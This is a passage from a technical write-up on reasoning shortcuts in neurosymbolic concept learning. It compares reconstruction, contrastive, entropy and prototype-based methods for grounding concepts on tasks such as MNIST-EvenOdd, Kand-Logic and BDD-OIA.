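The survey gives no training schedule for either loss. The steps below are an untested proposal based on the conditions for the guarantees and the failures in the experiments.

The order of training matters because of the hump in the label loss. An extractor trained first on labels alone may settle on a three-digit shortcut that is hard to leave, so the added loss should be active from the start of label training. Training the concept layer on the added loss alone is also risky. It could give the ten digits ten distinct names, but only 2 of the 3,628,800 possible namings satisfy the sums in MNIST-EvenOdd, and the label loss would then have to undo confident predictions. Pretraining should therefore be limited to the hidden layers.

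For reconstruction, the steps are:

1. Give each object its own decoder and a style code of only a few numbers.
2. If pretraining seems useful, train the hidden layers as an ordinary autoencoder, then attach a new concept layer whose predictions are close to uniform.
3. Train on the label loss and the reconstruction loss together. For the first few epochs, give the decoder only the sampled concepts, so that it can't learn to rely on the style code instead.
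4. Add the style code and slowly raise the reconstruction weight. Lower it again if the label F1 on validation data falls below that of a run without reconstruction.
5. Shuffle the concepts among the images while leaving the style codes in place. If the reconstruction loss hardly rises, the decoder is ignoring the concepts.

For a contrastive loss, they are:

1. Look through a sample of altered copies and drop any alteration that changes a concept.
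2. If pretraining seems useful, train the hidden layers with a projection head, then replace the head with a new concept layer.
3. Apply InfoNCE to the concept probabilities of single objects, and compute the label loss on the same altered copies to save a third pass.
4. Start with a moderate temperature, such as 0.5, and lower it later, since merging two rare concepts hardly raises the loss at moderate temperatures.
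5. Check that the two copies of an image usually get the same concept. If the concept frequencies are known, also compare the loss with the value for a correct extractor. A higher value suggests collapse or unstable predictions, and a lower one suggests that the extractor is splitting concepts.

With either loss, the developer should count the names the extractor uses on validation data. The survey also recommends training several predictors to high label accuracy and comparing their concepts. If they disagree, at least one has learned a shortcut, but agreement proves little. For example, if a per-digit loss works perfectly on MNIST-EvenOdd and each run is equally likely to end in the true map or the exchange, five runs will all agree one time in sixteen.

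### How many labels settle the names

Neither loss changes when the concepts swap names, so the rules, more varied training data or concept labels have to determine which name belongs to which concept. In the appendix of the counting paper, Marconato and colleagues work out how much concept labels help.

Suppose that every concept vector occurs in training, that the network can implement any map, and that annotators label ν_y of the |C_y| concept vectors that yield the label y. The optimal map must send each of these to itself. Without reconstruction, each of the remaining |C_y| − ν_y vectors can still go to any of the |C_y| members of the set, including those already taken. The number of optimal maps is therefore

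Π_y |C_y|^(|C_y| − ν_y).

With perfect reconstruction, the places of the labelled vectors are no longer available. The other vectors share out the remaining |C_y| − ν_y places without repetition, so the number of optimal maps falls to

Π_y (|C_y| − ν_y)!

The same formula holds for a contrastive loss in the ideal case. For three-bit parity, the counts are:

| Labelled vectors for each parity | Optimal maps without reconstruction | Optimal maps with reconstruction |
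|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction makes the last label in each set unnecessary, because only one place is left for the last vector. Six labelled vectors are then enough, instead of eight. For the sum of two digits, 81 of the 100 pairs would need labels instead of 98. This is a modest reduction if the goal is to remove every shortcut. Marconato and colleagues note in their workshop paper that the number of labels needed grows linearly with the number of possible concept combinations, which doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept.

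A factorised extractor needs far fewer labels, because a label for one digit applies wherever that digit occurs. In MNIST-EvenOdd, α(4) = 10 − t, so labelling the digit 4 forces t = 6 and fixes all five even digits. Similarly, α(9) = 10 − s, so labelling 9 forces s = 1 and fixes the odd digits. Labelling any one even digit and any one odd digit would work equally well.

A per-digit loss leaves only the true map and the full exchange, so one labelled digit is enough to identify the true map. A joint decoder leaves four maps, and the choice of digit matters. Labelling 4 leaves only the true map, but labelling 9 also leaves the map that merges 0 and 8.

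Takemura and colleagues show that such queries need at least log(k + 1)/log r labels, rounded up, where r is the number of possible names and k is the number of alternative maps. Labelling every concept on which the maps disagree is always enough. In each round, their greedy repair labels a concept that one of the remaining shortcuts gets wrong. In their task with the digits 0 to 3, one label reduces the eight one-to-one maps to two (their introduction says four), and a second label leaves only the correct one.

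These counts assume that the network learns to recognize the labelled digits in all images of them. DeepProbLog failed to do this on MNIST-EvenOdd even with labels for every 4 and 9, so two labelled digits are enough only in principle.

When a task is too large for its shortcuts to be listed, a method called bears can help annotators choose which concepts to label. It trains an ensemble of extractors to get the right answers through different concepts, then averages their predictions. The averaged predictions are uncertain for concepts on which the extractors disagree, and annotators label those first. According to the survey, this works better than using the uncertainty of a single predictor, and 5 to 10 extractors are enough.

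### Partners for the two losses

Factorising the extractor is the most useful first step when the input splits into objects, because it leaves so few maps that an injectivity condition is enough to distinguish between them. It also reduces the number of training examples needed, because the network learns from every object with the same weights.

The survey reports a theorem by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth for extractors of this kind. It applies when the rules give a different label to each pair of equal digits, as addition does. If the label error is small, the concept error for pairs is then at most proportional to its square root. A label error of 1% could therefore still mean a concept error of around 10%. The theorem gives no guarantee for MNIST-EvenOdd, where two equal digits never occur together in training.

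Adding a second task that uses the same concepts can help a model learn the intended concepts without concept labels. Marconato and colleagues tested this on three kinds of digit pair: 0 with 1, 0 with 2, and 1 with 3. When the three predictors predicted only the sum, their concept F1 was about zero. When they predicted only the product, it ranged from 38 to 78, because 2 occurs only with 0, so the product is correct whatever value the model gives the 2. When they predicted both, it was at least 98 for every predictor.

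But the second task has to distinguish between the maps that remain. Marconato and colleagues' survey describes a model that predicts the sum of two digits and whether the first is larger. A map that turns 2 into 1, 3 into 4, 4 into 3 and 5 into 6 still gives the correct labels for both tasks on their training pairs. Reconstruction and contrastive losses wouldn't remove this map either, because it is one-to-one.

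Once a loss has ruled out collapse, a simple second label can be enough to identify the true map. Suppose each pair in MNIST-EvenOdd also came with a yes-or-no label for whether both digits are even. This label alone would reduce the 36 maps to 9, because t must be even and s must be odd. A per-digit loss alone leaves two maps, the true one and the exchange. Adding the label to that loss leaves only the true map, because the exchange turns even digits into odd ones.

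Of the terms that can be combined with a reconstruction or contrastive loss, an entropy term adds the least overhead. On a scale where 0 means the model uses all ten digits equally often and 1 means it uses only one, the true map for MNIST-EvenOdd has a penalty of about 0.02, while a map that uses only 3, 5 and 7 has a penalty of about 0.53. An entropy term may therefore keep the extractor from collapsing onto a few digits early in training. Both combinations that gave DeepProbLog good concepts on MNIST-EvenOdd included one.

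Smoothing combines poorly with reconstruction because it keeps the extractor from becoming too confident, while reconstruction works best when each prediction identifies one concept. For example, if there are ten equally common digits, smoothing might make the extractor spread 10% of its probability over the nine wrong ones. If the decoder then receives one sampled digit, the content term can't fall below about 0.54, even if the most likely digit is always correct. Merging two equally common digits gives an only slightly higher value, 0.69 per affected image.

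Smoothing affects InfoNCE with cosine similarity much less. Two copies of the same digit still get identical predictions, and the prediction vectors for different digits remain almost orthogonal. At a temperature of 0.5, the same amount of smoothing raises the contrastive loss by only about 0.03.

### Prototypes as an alternative

If a developer can label a few images, prototypes are the strongest competitor to both losses. In the method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia, a network turns each image into a vector, and the prototype of a concept is the average vector of its labelled examples. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

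p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖f(x) − m_c′‖²)

Here f(x) is the vector for the image and m_c is the prototype of concept c. When there are enough labelled examples to set some aside, training adds a loss for classifying labelled examples to the usual loss from the rules.

Expanding the squared distances shows that the prototype classifier is an ordinary softmax layer with weights and offsets computed from the prototypes. The labelled images therefore determine the weights at every training step, whereas an ordinary network can learn them freely, which lets it attach any name to any cluster.

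With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 4 to 96 on MNIST-EvenOdd. It rose from 25 to 94 on Kand-Logic, where the concepts are the shapes and colours of simple figures. Labelling every 4 and 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd takes about 3,360 labels if the training pairs are equally common. In the same study, those labels together with entropy and reconstruction gave DeepProbLog a score of 98 but the Semantic Loss only 35. With prototypes, the Semantic Loss reached 98.

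Some of the gain comes from the labelled images rather than the prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also pretrained ordinary extractors on these images and more than 150 altered versions of them. With these extractors, DeepProbLog scored 91 on Kand-Logic, almost as high as the prototype model, but 55 on MNIST-EvenOdd, far below it.

Under their theorem, one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of those concepts. The theorem assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype and that different concepts lie closest to different prototypes. This assumption already excludes collapse, so a contrastive loss might complement prototypes by helping the network form separate clusters.

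Such help would matter most for concepts without a labelled example. The method places their prototypes at random around the average of the known ones. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no example and to 42 when two had none.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prototypes but replaces the task-specific loss derived from the rules. Its method, Soft-PNet, first stores concept vectors that satisfy the rules. For each training input, it selects several that yield the correct label and gives more weight to those that fit the prototypes. The network then learns to match the weighted average of these candidates. If two digits sum to 10, for example, the stored list contains nine possible pairs, and the method uses the labelled images to judge which pair best fits the input.

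Training uses the loss from the stored solutions only after a warm-up on the labelled images. This warm-up can teach the concept layer the correct names, unlike one with reconstruction or InfoNCE.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, Soft-PNet identified 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searches the valid solutions without prototypes. Galván-López and colleagues also ran the prototype method with the Semantic Loss and got 85%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for that combination, so Soft-PNet's advantage on this task is uncertain. The two prototype methods were about equally accurate on Kand-Logic and small Sudoku boards. Soft-PNet took 14% less time per epoch on MNIST-EvenOdd and about half the time on Sudoku.

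In Galván-López and colleagues' Sudoku test, digit accuracy fell from 99% to 73% when they kept only one candidate solution per input, and to 90% when they removed the prototypes. They nevertheless describe the prototypes as the most important part of the method. The quality of the stored solutions also limits the method, and a representative set may be hard to produce when the rules allow very many irregular combinations.

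Driving scenes remain difficult for prototypes too. Galván-López and colleagues leave the driving dataset BDD-OIA to future work. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 frames. This lowered DeepProbLog's collapse score from 0.82 to 0.35 but raised its concept F1 only from 8 to 16.
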